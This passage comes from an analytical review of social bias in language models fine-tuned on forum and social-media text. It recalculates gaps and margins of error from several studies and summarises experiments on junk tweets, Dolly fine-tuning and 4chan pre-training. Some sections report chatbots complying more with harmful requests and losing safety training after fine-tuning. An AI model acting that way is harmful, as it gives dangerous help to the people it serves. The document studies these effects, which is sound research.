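The insults contribute the same amount to every group, so subtraction removes them and leaves

$$G_m(a,b) = (1-p)\,G_{\text{base}}(a,b)$$

If half the replies are insults of this kind, every gap halves, although the model has learned nothing about treating groups equally.

The WallStreetBets model is the obvious one to check for this effect. If all-purpose insults each had the maximum toxicity of 1, they would have to make up about 36% of replies to raise the model's toxicity from 0.060 to 0.403. Every gap would then shrink to 64% of its original size. The sentiment gap between Christians and Muslims would fall from 0.130 to 0.083. It fell to 0.007, so indiscriminate abuse might account for part of the narrowing.

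Dilution can't account for all of the changes. It should have reduced the toxicity gap between poor and rich people from 0.051 to 0.032, but the gap was still 0.047. Dilution also can't reverse a gap, as happened between Jews and Christians, or widen one. The NoNewNormal model's gap between Jews and Christians widened from 0.025 to 0.090, even though its toxicity level more than tripled.

VADER's scale can also compress a gap. As *Tweet Influence on Market Trends* (2024) explains, VADER adds up the scores of the words in a text and then squeezes the total $x$ into the range from -1 to 1:

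$$\text{sentiment score} = \frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2 + \alpha}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ is normally 15, so a fall in the word total from 0 to -1 lowers the score by 0.25, but a fall from -8 to -9 lowers it by only about 0.02. An extra slur therefore barely changes the score of a reply that is already very negative. The WallStreetBets model's averages are near 0, far from the end of the scale, but an average near 0 can include both very positive and very negative replies. One of the model's replies about asexual people scored -0.966.

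Differences and ratios can also give conflicting impressions. GPT-Neo's text about poor people was 3.7 times as toxic as its text about rich people, while the WallStreetBets model's was 1.2 times as toxic, yet the difference between the averages was nearly the same in both models. The same difference produces a larger ratio when both scores are close to zero than when both are high, so ratios need to be reported with the average scores.

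The Dortmund prompts may keep gaps small because each names only one group. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) found that models show much less bias when asked about one group at a time than when made to choose between two. On gender stereotypes taken from Reddit, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a gap, on a scale from -1 to 1, of about 0.13 with separate questions and 0.75 with a forced choice. The difference largely disappeared when the question contained enough information to settle the answer. Unlike GPT-Neo, these were large models trained to follow instructions, and they picked answers instead of writing replies. Still, a near-zero gap like the WallStreetBets model's 0.007 is weak evidence that a model has no preference.

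### How much could be noise

Wald and Pfahler report no standard deviations or significance tests, but their design allows a rough estimate of the noise. The 266 prompts come to about three for each label. Christians and Muslims have three labels each, which makes about nine prompts and 450 replies per group. If individual sentiment scores have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.5, a plausible figure for a scale from -1 to 1, the standard error of a gap is

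$$SE(G) = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n_a} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n_b}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{450} + \frac{0.25}{450}} \approx 0.033$$

The 95% margin of error for a gap between two averages is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 0.07. A change in the gap involves four averages, which raises the margin to about 0.09.

Both margins treat the 450 replies as independent, but each prompt produced 50 of them. If the wording of "What do you think about Islam?" tends to draw hostile replies, it can affect all 50. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) warns against pooling repeated answers to the same question for this reason, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole groups of related answers together. The grouping matters for a claim about how a model writes about Muslims, because the nine prompts are a small sample of the possible ways of asking. The replies can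 be treated as independent draws if the claim is only about these nine prompts.

The usual correction is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, gives as

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the number of replies per prompt, and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between prompts. With 50 replies per prompt and $\rho$ at only 0.05, the design effect is 3.45. The 450 replies then carry about as much information as 130 independent ones, and margins of error grow by a factor of 1.86, the square root of 3.45. The value of $\rho$ is a guess, but the resulting factor is within the range Miller found on three real tests, where allowing for related questions multiplied the standard errors by 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05.

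The toxicity margins below use the largest possible variance, so they don't require a guess about the standard deviation. For a score between 0 and 1 with an average of $\bar{s}$, that maximum is $\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})$. The margins are based on assumed counts of 450 replies about Christians and 600 about Jews, and about 1,150 about rich people and 1,300 about poor people.

| Finding | Size | Margin, independent replies | Margin, shared prompts |
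|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fall in the rich-poor sentiment gap | 0.155 | 0.056 | 0.104 |
| ChristianChat: Christian-Muslim sentiment gap | 0.236 | 0.065 | 0.121 |
| ChristianChat: change in that gap | 0.106 | 0.092 | 0.172 |
| WallStreetBets: change in that gap | -0.123 | 0.092 | 0.172 |
| Difference between ChristianChat's gap and WallStreetBets' | 0.229 | 0.092 | 0.172 |
| NoNewNormal: Jewish-Christian toxicity gap | 0.090 | 0.043 | 0.079 |
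| NoNewNormal: change in that gap | 0.065 | 0.048 | 0.089 |
| Difference between NoNewNormal's gap and WallStreetBets' | 0.144 | 0.073 | 0.135 |

Every finding in the table exceeds the margin of error calculated as if the replies were independent. When the margin accounts for shared prompts, the fall in the rich-poor gap and the gaps within the ChristianChat and NoNewNormal models still exceed it, but the changes in the religious gaps do not. It is therefore uncertain whether fine-tuning on ChristianChat made GPT-Neo less fair to Muslims or most of the gap was already there.

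The evidence for differences between community models is stronger. ChristianChat and WallStreetBets moved the gap between Christians and Muslims in opposite directions, so the two models differ more from each other than either does from GPT-Neo. The same is true of NoNewNormal and WallStreetBets for the gap between Jews and Christians. These comparisons also avoid the difference in prompt format. The Dortmund experiment's main claim, that different datasets produce different biases, is therefore better supported than most claims about what fine-tuning added to the base model.

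These margins could be too wide because all the models answered the same prompts, and a prompt that draws hostile replies from one model may draw them from the others. Miller recommends subtracting two models' scores question by question so that these shared effects cancel. This requires an average for each prompt, but Wald and Pfahler published only averages for each group.

The margins could also be too narrow, because standard formulas are unreliable with only nine prompts per group. *GYROval* cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters (here, prompts) for corrected standard errors, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) warns against relying on the central limit theorem for small samples. If clustering tripled the errors, as in Miller's worst case, the ChristianChat model's gap of 0.236 would still exceed its margin, but the two differences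 between community models and the smallest fall in the rich-poor gap would not. None of the margins includes the variation from retraining each model with a new random seed.

The number of possible comparisons also raises the risk of mistaking chance for an effect. The 15 groups form 16 pairs within their categories, so six community models yield 96 changes in gap for sentiment and another 96 for toxicity. If fine-tuning had no effect on any gap, about five changes in each set would still exceed a correctly calculated 95% margin by chance. *evalci* corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence for significance as the number of comparisons grows, including unreported ones. The fall in the rich-poor gap is less exposed to this problem because it appears in all six models. But all six falls are measured from the same GPT-Neo average, so if that average was too high by chance, all six are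 exaggerated.

### Where the text goes further than the tables

The NoNewNormal model's scores give little support to Wald and Pfahler's statement that it "displays anti-Asian tendencies". Its average sentiment was -0.007 for Asians and -0.000 for White people, a difference far smaller than any of the margins above. Its toxicity was lower for Asians (0.158) than for White people (0.190) or Black people (0.245). The scores do suggest that fine-tuning on NoNewNormal removed a preference, since GPT-Neo's sentiment was 0.092 higher for Asians than for White people.

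Wald and Pfahler also describe the WallStreetBets model as "particularly biased" against Muslims. Muslims had the lowest average sentiment of the three religious groups, at -0.066, but Christians scored nearly as low, at -0.059. Only Jews had a positive score, at 0.078. Elsewhere they call the same model anti-Christian, anti-Muslim and pro-Judaism, which fits the scores better, although "pro-Judaism" is hard to reconcile with the average toxicity of 0.342 in the model's text about Jews.

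Their claim that all seven models are biased against Muslims and Black people depends on the measure. In the Cryptocurrency and COVID models, text about Muslims was slightly less toxic than text about Christians, and in the ChristianChat model, text about Black people was slightly less toxic than text about White people. These differences are small enough to be noise, so they don't establish the opposite claim.

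Wald and Pfahler describe the COVID model as negatively biased towards Black people, whose average sentiment of -0.110 was the lowest in the experiment. But the gap between the model's highest- and lowest-scoring racial groups was 0.116, smaller than GPT-Neo's gap of 0.162. Fine-tuning on the COVID dataset lowered the average for Black people by 0.264, but the highest average for any racial group fell further, from 0.316 to 0.006. The toxicity gap between Black and White people also narrowed, from 0.021 to 0.009. The low sentiment score for Black people thus reflects a general fall in sentiment on top of a gap that GPT-Neo already had.

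## Do community models match the communities they were trained on?

The six community models in the Dortmund experiment differ because their training data differ, but the NoNewNormal model's attitude to Jews is not necessarily that of NoNewNormal's members. To tell whether a model's bias matches its community's, researchers need evidence from outside the model. Some have used opinion surveys, and others the community's real posts, compared either in bulk or one reply at a time.

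### Partisan models and a national survey

*CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on 4.76 million tweets by Republicans and another on as many by Democrats. The tweets end on 10 April 2020. On that day the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of US voters, began asking 3,080 adults to rate 30 people and groups from 0 (unfavourable) to 100 (favourable).

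For each item, such as "Joe Biden" or "labor unions", each model generated 1,000 continuations of a short opening. A classifier built for tweets rated each continuation as negative (-1), neutral (0) or positive (1), and Jiang and colleagues used the average as their measure of the party's attitude. If the Democratic model had the higher average, they predicted that Democrats in the survey would rate the item more highly than Republicans did.

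With the opening "X is the" (or "are the"), the predictions were right for an average of 97.3% of items over five runs. The reported spread implies one mistake in four of the runs and none in the fifth. Simpler methods were almost as accurate.

| Method | Items predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Answering "Democrats" every time | 70.0% |
| Retrieving tweets by full name | 86.7% |
| Retrieving tweets by surname | 93.3% |
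| GPT-3 Curie, prompted only, best wording | 93.3% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, "X" | 84.7% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, "X is a" | 91.3% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, "X is" | 96.0% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, "X is the" | 97.3% |

Retrieval averages the sentiment of the training tweets that contain an item's name, without generating any text. Retrieval by surname got 28 of the 30 items right, about one fewer than the fine-tuned models got with their best prompt wording. This comparison favours the fine-tuned models, because their score is the best of four wordings that Jiang and colleagues tried on the same 30 items. Averaged over all four wordings, the fine-tuned models scored 92.3%, while the two kinds of retrieval averaged 90.0%. When VADER replaced the tweet classifier, the best fine-tuned score and retrieval by surname tied at 93.3%.

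The wording of the prompt matters partly because a bare name gives a model little context. The models often responded to one with fragments, such as the name followed by question marks, that express no clear attitude.

Much of the fine-tuned models' output repeated their training data. Of the texts that followed "X is the", 64.9% from the Republican model and 69.6% from the Democratic one already appeared in the training tweets. Jiang and colleagues trained for ten epochs, compared with two in the Dortmund study, and they recommend fewer epochs to reduce repetition. Copying makes 1,000 replies less informative than they seem, especially for groups that people rarely mention. The phrase "Hispanic people" occurs in only 28 of the Democratic tweets and 21 of the Republican ones, so the replies about them may repeat the same few tweets many times.

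Training a separate model for each party mattered. Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned a single GPT-2 on both sets of tweets and began its prompts with "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think". Its accuracy was between 38.0% and 53.3%, worse than answering "Democrats" every time. They suggest that the parties' opposing attitudes cancelled out. Another possible reason is that the tweets apparently carried no party labels, so the model had little chance to learn which ones Democrats had written.

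#### Few of the items are demographic groups

The survey comparison is weaker evidence about social bias than about politics. Sixteen of the 30 items are public figures, and most of the rest are political, such as socialists, big business and the two parties. Only five are plainly demographic groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic, White and transgender people.

The political items are easier because the parties' ratings are further apart. Republicans gave Donald Trump an average rating of 78 and Democrats gave him 18, whereas the parties' ratings of each racial group differed by less than 10 points. The fine-tuned models typically misjudged which party rated White people higher. Republicans did, while Democrats gave the other four demographic groups higher ratings. A pair of models that misses only White people therefore does no better on these five groups than always answering "Democrats".

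The test also covers only which party is warmer toward an item, so two models that were much too hostile to everyone could still have got every item right. It does not cover how either party ranks different groups. In the survey, Republicans rated White people 10.7 points above Black people, while Democrats rated Black people 5.0 points above White people. A community model would have to reproduce these gaps before anyone could treat its bias as its community's, and Jiang and colleagues did not test whether their models do.

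### Matching the overall tone of the posts

Few online communities have a survey of their members, so researchers more often compare generated text with real posts. Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, did this for six Twitter communities concerned with dieting and body image, including one that promoted eating disorders and one that opposed them. Chu and colleagues identified the communities from clusters of users who retweeted one another, then fine-tuned a copy of Meta's Llama-3 for each community on up to 10,000 of its tweets. For comparison, they asked Llama-3, without fine-tuning, to imitate 250 of a community's tweets included in the prompt.

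Researchers measured eleven emotions, such as anger, joy and trust, in tweets generated by fine-tuned models and a prompted model, and scored the tweets' toxicity with Detoxify. For most communities, the fine-tuned models came closer than the prompted model to the real tweets' mix of emotions and range of toxicity scores.

Other comparisons also mostly favoured fine-tuning. Chu and colleagues trained a classifier that could tell the six communities' real tweets apart with an accuracy of 0.74. On generated tweets, its F1 score (a measure of correct classification from 0 to 1) was 0.53 for the fine-tuned models and 0.40 for the prompted one. A specialist in eating disorders on social media compared 300 pairs of tweets and chose the fine-tuned model's as the better match in 248. The exception was a community interested in weight-loss drugs, where the fine-tuned model's text was further in meaning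 from the real tweets than the prompted model's (a distance of 1.99 against 0.90).

Copying is a less likely explanation here than in *CommunityLM*, because Chu and colleagues discarded any generated tweet that closely resembled a training tweet. But they did not separate the tweets by the social group described, so their results cover a model's overall toxicity and mood, not how these vary from group to group.

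Toxicity is also a poor guide to what a community believes. The most toxic tweets came from the community opposed to eating disorders, whose members criticise diet culture and people who glorify such illnesses. To measure beliefs more directly, Chu and colleagues gave the fine-tuned models a screening questionnaire for eating disorders. The model trained on the community that promoted eating disorders scored 45.0 for concern about weight and shape, while the model trained on the community that opposed them scored 13.3. This order is plausible, but no community members took the questionnaire, so neither score can be compared with a human one.

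A model can reach a realistic level of rudeness without learning it from the community it is supposed to imitate. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) fine-tuned four chatbots on at most 2,000 tweets about random subjects, all mild enough to pass OpenAI's content filter. The chatbots rarely swore before fine-tuning, but afterwards they swore at about the same rate as people did in a separate collection of tweets on controversial subjects, around 3.5%. GPT-4o's score on a broader measure of offensive language rose from 0.0086 to 0.021, matching the human score.

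The training tweets may have contained some swearing, since a filter for harmful content can let mild profanity through. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have undone some of the chatbots' preference training. In either case, a chatbot that swears as much as a forum's members may not have learned whom they swear at.

### Fine-tuned models, reply by reply

A model can match a community's average mood while getting the mood of many individual replies wrong. Suppose a forum's members react angrily to half of all news stories and cheerfully to the rest. A model that chose between anger and cheer by tossing a coin would match the forum's overall mood, but only half its replies would have the right mood. If the stories that made members angry were all about immigrants, the model would also fail to reproduce the forum's bias.

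Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, compared generated posts and replies with those written by X users. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on political posts and replies, and also prompted the same model with examples of a user's earlier exchanges. The table gives the correlations between generated and real replies, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

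| Replies | Measure | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Sentiment | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| English | Offensive language | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| English | Hate | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| German | Sentiment | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| German | Offensive language | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| German | Hate | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning helped considerably in English, but a correlation of 0.59 still accounts for only about a third of the variation in the real replies' sentiment. The results for hate were inconsistent. In English posts by politicians, as opposed to replies by ordinary users, fine-tuning lowered the correlation from 0.33 to 0.20. The German figures are harder to interpret because Münker and colleagues scored both languages with classifiers trained on English, and poor scoring could account for some of the apparent failure to imitate German users.

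Ghaffari and colleagues found a sharper contrast between overall sentiment and individual replies on Reddit. Fine-tuning brought the mix of sentiment much closer to that of real comments, but it made the models' replies slightly less similar in meaning to the members' actual replies. The fine-tuned models scored between 0.79 and 0.80 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, against 0.83 for the base model.

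The replies were also hard to match to particular communities. Ghaffari and colleagues trained a classifier to guess which of ten communities a generated reply was meant to represent, and its best F1 score was 0.26, or 2.6 times chance. It reached that score on replies from the model trained on communities defined by subreddit. That model's text was the least like real comments overall among the five community-conditioned versions, scoring 0.079 on MAUVE, which runs from 0 to 1. The version that grouped users by what they wrote about produced the most realistic text, at 0.205, but its communities were the hardest to tell apart.

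### Prompted models

Models that are given a description of a community, but not trained on its posts, provide indirect evidence about community models. They still show how misleading an aggregate match can be. *Handle with CARE* used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to simulate Reddit users' reactions to news about COVID-19. Some prompts contained only the news article, some added the subreddit's name, and others added its name, its description and an instruction to reason step by step about the community.

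With the fullest prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the right amount of sarcasm but often put it in the wrong places. About 22.2% of the real reactions were sarcastic, compared with 37.3% of the model's when it was not told the community and 22.2% with the fullest prompt. Between those two conditions, however, the share of its reactions whose tone matched at least one real reaction to the same post fell from 36% to 31%.

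Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro the subreddit's name made little difference to how often it matched the community's broad attitude (positive, negative or neutral). It was right 63% of the time without the name and 62% with it. Both scores are close to the 68% for the most upvoted real comment and well above the 40% for a randomly chosen tone. A model can do fairly well from the news story alone, so a good score is weak evidence that it understands a particular community.

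The benefits were also uneven. Compared with the prompt without a community, the fullest prompt improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's match in tone for 71 subreddits and worsened it for 103. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 88 improved and 88 worsened. Both models were also too negative about stories that had drawn neutral or positive reactions. *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities* (Jain, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias in the much older Gemini 1.0 Pro, which showed too much anger and too little joy when it imitated users of a science subreddit.

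Disagreement within a community is even harder for prompted models to reproduce. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models on 6,919 Reddit communities. It used votes on comments to estimate how each community's support was divided among possible responses, usually four. The best model picked the most popular response 40% of the time. When models had to predict the full division of support, the highest correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the responses was 0.17. Accuracy was lower for communities with fewer subscribers, so success with a famous community such as US Democrats may not carry over to a small forum.

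### What a model adds to scoring the posts

Instead of prompting a community model, researchers can collect the posts that mention a group and score them directly. This takes less compute, and anyone who doubts a score can read the posts behind it. It also avoids the effects of prompt wording and of biases from the base model's pre-training. In *CommunityLM*, the simplest version of this method came within about one item of the best fine-tuned models.

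Simple methods also did well in *VASTU* (2026), a test of recognising online communities' values. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the best prompted language model scored 0.60. Fine-tuning a language model with 4 billion parameters raised its score only to about the level of logistic regression. A smaller model built for classifying text did best, at 0.74, but it doesn't write replies.

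A generative model has some advantages over retrieving real posts. It can connect different names for the same person. In Jiang and colleagues' test, retrieval gave two fewer correct answers when tweets had to contain a full name. A generative model can also answer the same question about every group, while real posts about different groups often cover different subjects.

The largest potential advantage of a community model is that it can respond to something its community has never discussed. Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025), in *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, tested this with models of Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers and of US conservatives and liberals. They suppressed the models' knowledge of particular events, then showed them vague descriptions, such as a report of alleged crimes by Russian troops in a Ukrainian town. A classifier sorted the responses by how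 they handled the uncertainty, such as by disputing the report or asking for evidence. Each model's mix of responses stayed close to its real community's, while models of the opposing community or of no community were much further away.

This supports the idea that a model can generalise beyond the posts. But it happened both with fine-tuned models and with models that were only told to act as, say, a pro-Russian war blogger. The prompted models must have drawn on information about such bloggers from their earlier training, and the fine-tuned ones may have done so too. Gerard and colleagues acknowledge that they could not guarantee they had removed all information about the events.

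A community model adds most where posts are scarce, but there the base model also has the most influence and the answer is hard to check. If a forum has thousands of posts about a group and the model's output differs from them, the posts are better evidence of what the forum's members write. If it has only a dozen, the model's answer is a hypothesis to check with the members. Scoring a community model's output is still useful, because a developer who plans to release the model needs to know what it writes about Muslims, whether or not the forum's members would agree.

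### Active posters and everyone else

Even a model that reproduced every post perfectly would represent a community's members in proportion to how much they post. In a forum of 1,000 members, for example, ten might write 90 posts each about tenants, another hundred might write one each, and the rest might write none. Those ten would then supply 90% of the training examples on the subject, although they are only 1% of the members.

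If member $i$ has attitude $a_i$ and writes $n_i$ posts, the average attitude over posts differs from the average over all $N$ members by

$$\frac{\sum_i n_i a_i}{\sum_i n_i} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n, a)}{\bar{n}}$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average number of posts per member and $\operatorname{Cov}(n,a)$ is the covariance between activity and attitude. Unequal activity does no harm if frequent and infrequent posters have the same attitudes on average. It distorts the result when people post more because they feel more strongly in one direction.

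Studies often make the imbalance worse by selecting the most active or committed users. Münker and colleagues kept only the most active users and say that their models' performance mainly reflects those users' behaviour. Jiang and colleagues began with about 1.07 million active US Twitter users. They counted people as Democrats only if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans only if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. Fewer than a quarter of the users met either definition. The training data therefore excluded people who followed politicians on both sides, and probably many with mixed or weak loyalties.

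Both partisan models reproduced Twitter users' enthusiasm for Andrew Yang, a candidate for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. The models rated him highly, and retrieval from the tweets themselves ranked him first among the 16 public figures for Democrats and third for Republicans. In the survey, he ranked eleventh among Democrats and eighth among Republicans. Jiang and colleagues attribute the result to Twitter users being an unrepresentative sample of the public.

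The same problem can affect minorities within a community. Chu and colleagues warn that approximating a community's behaviour inherently excludes them. For example, a model of a mostly male forum may represent what men there write about women but barely reflect the views of its female members. Limiting the number of training posts from each author would reduce the influence of the most active members, but those who only read would still be missing from the training data.

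## Experiments that vary the amount and kind of social media text

Forums differ in many ways at once, so instead of comparing them, some researchers have changed one or two properties of the training text, such as its toxicity or length, and kept the rest of the procedure fixed. Most measured general behaviour, such as how often a model is rude, and only a few measured gaps between groups.

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, an early example, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) continued pre-training GPT-2 on either toxic or non-toxic web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Each model then wrote short texts without a prompt, in batches of 25. The most toxic text in a batch scored 0.44 on average for the base model, 0.80 after training on toxic pages and 0.30 after training on non-toxic pages. These scores are much higher than an average over all the texts would be, because they count only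 the worst text in each batch. Given harmless prompts, the model trained on non-toxic pages still wrote at least one toxic text in 23% of batches. The experiment measured only general toxicity.

### Short popular tweets and long unpopular ones

Training text can change a model's behaviour without being abusive. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested how trivial but engaging tweets affect four chatbots, one from Meta's Llama family and three from Alibaba's Qwen family. They defined junk as tweets of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. Their control tweets had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. They trained each chatbot on five mixtures, from all junk to all control.

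The junk and control sets contained 1.22 million tokens each, and the models trained on their text for three passes. Xing and colleagues then trained these models on 5,000 instructions with answers, because the tweets had damaged their ability to follow instructions. The base models received the same instruction training, which makes the comparison fairer.

Two of the tests concern behavior. In one, GPT-4o rated how far a model complied with harmful requests, on a scale up to 100. The other used multiple-choice questions about what to do in described situations to produce a "psychopathy" score. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

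| Training text | Harmful compliance | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.4 | 2.2 |
| Control tweets only | 68.0 | 39.7 |
| 20% junk | 68.6 | 39.3 |
| 50% junk | 89.0 | 29.4 |
| 80% junk | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| Junk only | 88.8 | 75.7 |

Training on the control tweets alone raised the psychopathy score by 37.5 points, about half the rise that junk produced, and accounted for about a quarter of the rise in harmful compliance. Comparing the junk-trained model only with the base model would therefore overstate the effect of junk, because long tweets with little engagement cause some of the same changes.

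Xing and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B separately on the same amount of clean web pages and of randomly chosen tweets. Harmful compliance was 75.2 after the web pages and 83.1 after the tweets. Text that is not from social media therefore produced about half of the increase seen with junk, probably because further training of almost any kind weakens a chatbot's earlier safety training. Random tweets produced about four-fifths of it, so a developer who collects tweets without selecting them could expect most of the effect.

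#### Length, popularity and quality

The junk tweets were both short and popular, so Xing and colleagues tested the two properties separately. When they selected tweets by length alone, the harmful compliance score was 89.8 after training on short tweets and 61.2 after training on long ones. The second score was almost the same as the base model's. When they selected by popularity alone, the score was 71.2 after popular tweets and 64.8 after unpopular ones. Length affected this score far more than popularity did, but popularity had a larger effect on the models' reasoning on science questions.

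Abuse in the tweets probably does not explain most of the change, since the average toxicity score was only 0.052 for junk tweets and 0.031 for control tweets. Junk tweets were also more negative and angrier, which Xing and colleagues consider possible causes but have not tested.

Selecting tweets for quality did not protect the model either. In a further experiment, GPT-4o-mini sorted tweets into high-quality ones and junk such as clickbait, conspiracy theories and spam. Harmful compliance in Llama 3 8B was 83.8 after training on the high-quality tweets and 84.4 after training on the junk. The psychopathy scores were erratic, at 25.8 with no junk, 9.3 with 80% junk and 46.1 with only junk. Repeated training runs are needed to establish whether differences of ten or twenty points on that test are reliable.

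#### Four models, one large change in psychopathy

| Model | Harmful compliance: base | Control | Junk | Psychopathy: base | Control | Junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.8 | 43.2 | 44.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 67.0 | 71.2 | 88.0 | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.2 | 39.0 | 46.4 | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

Harmful compliance rose in all four models and was highest after junk tweets, though in Qwen2.5 7B the junk and control tweets had almost the same effect. The large rise in psychopathy, the study's most striking result, occurred only in Llama 3 8B. In Qwen3 4B, the psychopathy score fell after both kinds of tweets. It would therefore be a mistake to expect tweets in general to cause such a rise.

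None of the tests compared social groups. A model that has become more likely to help with harmful requests may be equally likely to do so whichever group they target.

### Harmless text and unpredictable changes

Other chatbots have also become more toxic after training on non-toxic text. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) gave 2,400 prompts to 28 small models and used a classifier to identify toxic replies. They compared models before and after the developers' instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on instructions and answers). They then fine-tuned the resulting chatbots on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary tasks such as answering questions and summarising. The table shows the percentage of toxic replies.

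| Model | Pre-trained only | Instruction-tuned | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Phi-3 mini | not released | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | not released | 3.9 | 6.4 |

The developers' tuning reduced toxicity in every model that Hawkins and colleagues could check. Fine-tuning for one pass through the Dolly dataset then reversed much of that improvement in all the models except Llama 2. Hawkins and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The models may forget their safety training, in which case their toxicity should return to the pre-trained rate. Or they may learn a new style from the data, in which case different models trained on the same data should end up with similar toxicity rates.

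The figures fit the idea of a new style somewhat better. The six chatbots' toxicity rates ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before Dolly and from 5.8% to 8.8% afterwards. Gemma 2B also became more toxic than it had been before any instruction tuning, which forgetting alone would not explain. But six models are too few to settle the question, and both processes may contribute.

#### Publicly shared models

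Hawkins and colleagues also tested fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Two were versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one tuned for Chinese and the other for German. Over all 2,400 prompts, neither differed credibly from the original. On 1,000 prompts chosen for severe toxicity, the Chinese version gave credibly more toxic replies than the original (10.2% compared with 7.2%), and the German version gave credibly fewer (5.7%).

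A user could not have predicted this from the models' stated purposes, since both developers were trying to improve performance in a particular language. The documentation did not fully describe the training data and methods, and none of the shared models came with safety results. Even a full description might not have been enough, because the effect of fine-tuning also depends on the starting model. The same Dolly data raised toxicity by 7.7 percentage points in Gemma 2B and lowered it slightly in Llama 2.

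Even labels that refer to safety did not reliably indicate toxicity. An "uncensored" version of Llama 2 gave toxic replies to 10.0% of prompts, compared with 6.3% for the original. A version of Gemma 2 2B that its developer had altered to refuse less often gave toxic replies to 0.8%, compared with 0.6% for the original.

The prompts included 100 each on race, gender, age and religion. Hawkins and colleagues did not report separate rates for groups within these categories, such as Muslims and Christians, so the results don't measure differences between such groups. In Llama 2, the share of toxic replies to the gender prompts rose from 7% to 15% after instruction tuning, even as the overall rate fell. With only 100 prompts in each test, the margin of error for that difference is about 9 percentage points, so the rise could be due to chance.

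### 4chan posts in pre-training

Toxic text can have a different effect if a model is trained on it before safety training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pre-trained a small model, Olmo-1B, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus a share of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content, that ranged from 0% to 25%. They trained two models with different random seeds for each mixture, then tried several ways to make the models less toxic.

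The idea behind the experiment concerns how a model represents concepts internally. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in that space. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

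$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is independent of all the others and 1 if it coincides with another.

Entanglement matters for a technique called steering, in which software shifts the model's internal numbers while it writes. Suppose that the software moves a point $h$ a distance $\alpha$ away from toxicity. The amount of some other concept $j$ in the representation then changes by

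$$(h - \alpha v_{\text{tox}}) \cdot v_j - h \cdot v_j = -\alpha \, (v_{\text{tox}} \cdot v_j)$$

A model that has seen little toxic text may represent toxicity in a way that overlaps with other subjects, so steering the model strongly away from toxicity damages the rest of its writing. For example, if the directions for toxicity and medical language have an overlap of 0.8, removing 10 units of toxicity also removes 8 units of medical language, compared with only 2 units if the overlap is 0.2.

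In a toy model, Li and colleagues found that a rare pattern became less entangled as they added examples of it. They also found that a simple classifier was slightly but significantly better at recognising toxic text from Olmo-1B's internal activations when the model's training text included 4chan.

The next table gives toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, for replies to prompts from a dataset called ToxiGen.

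| Treatment after pre-training | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 27.45 |

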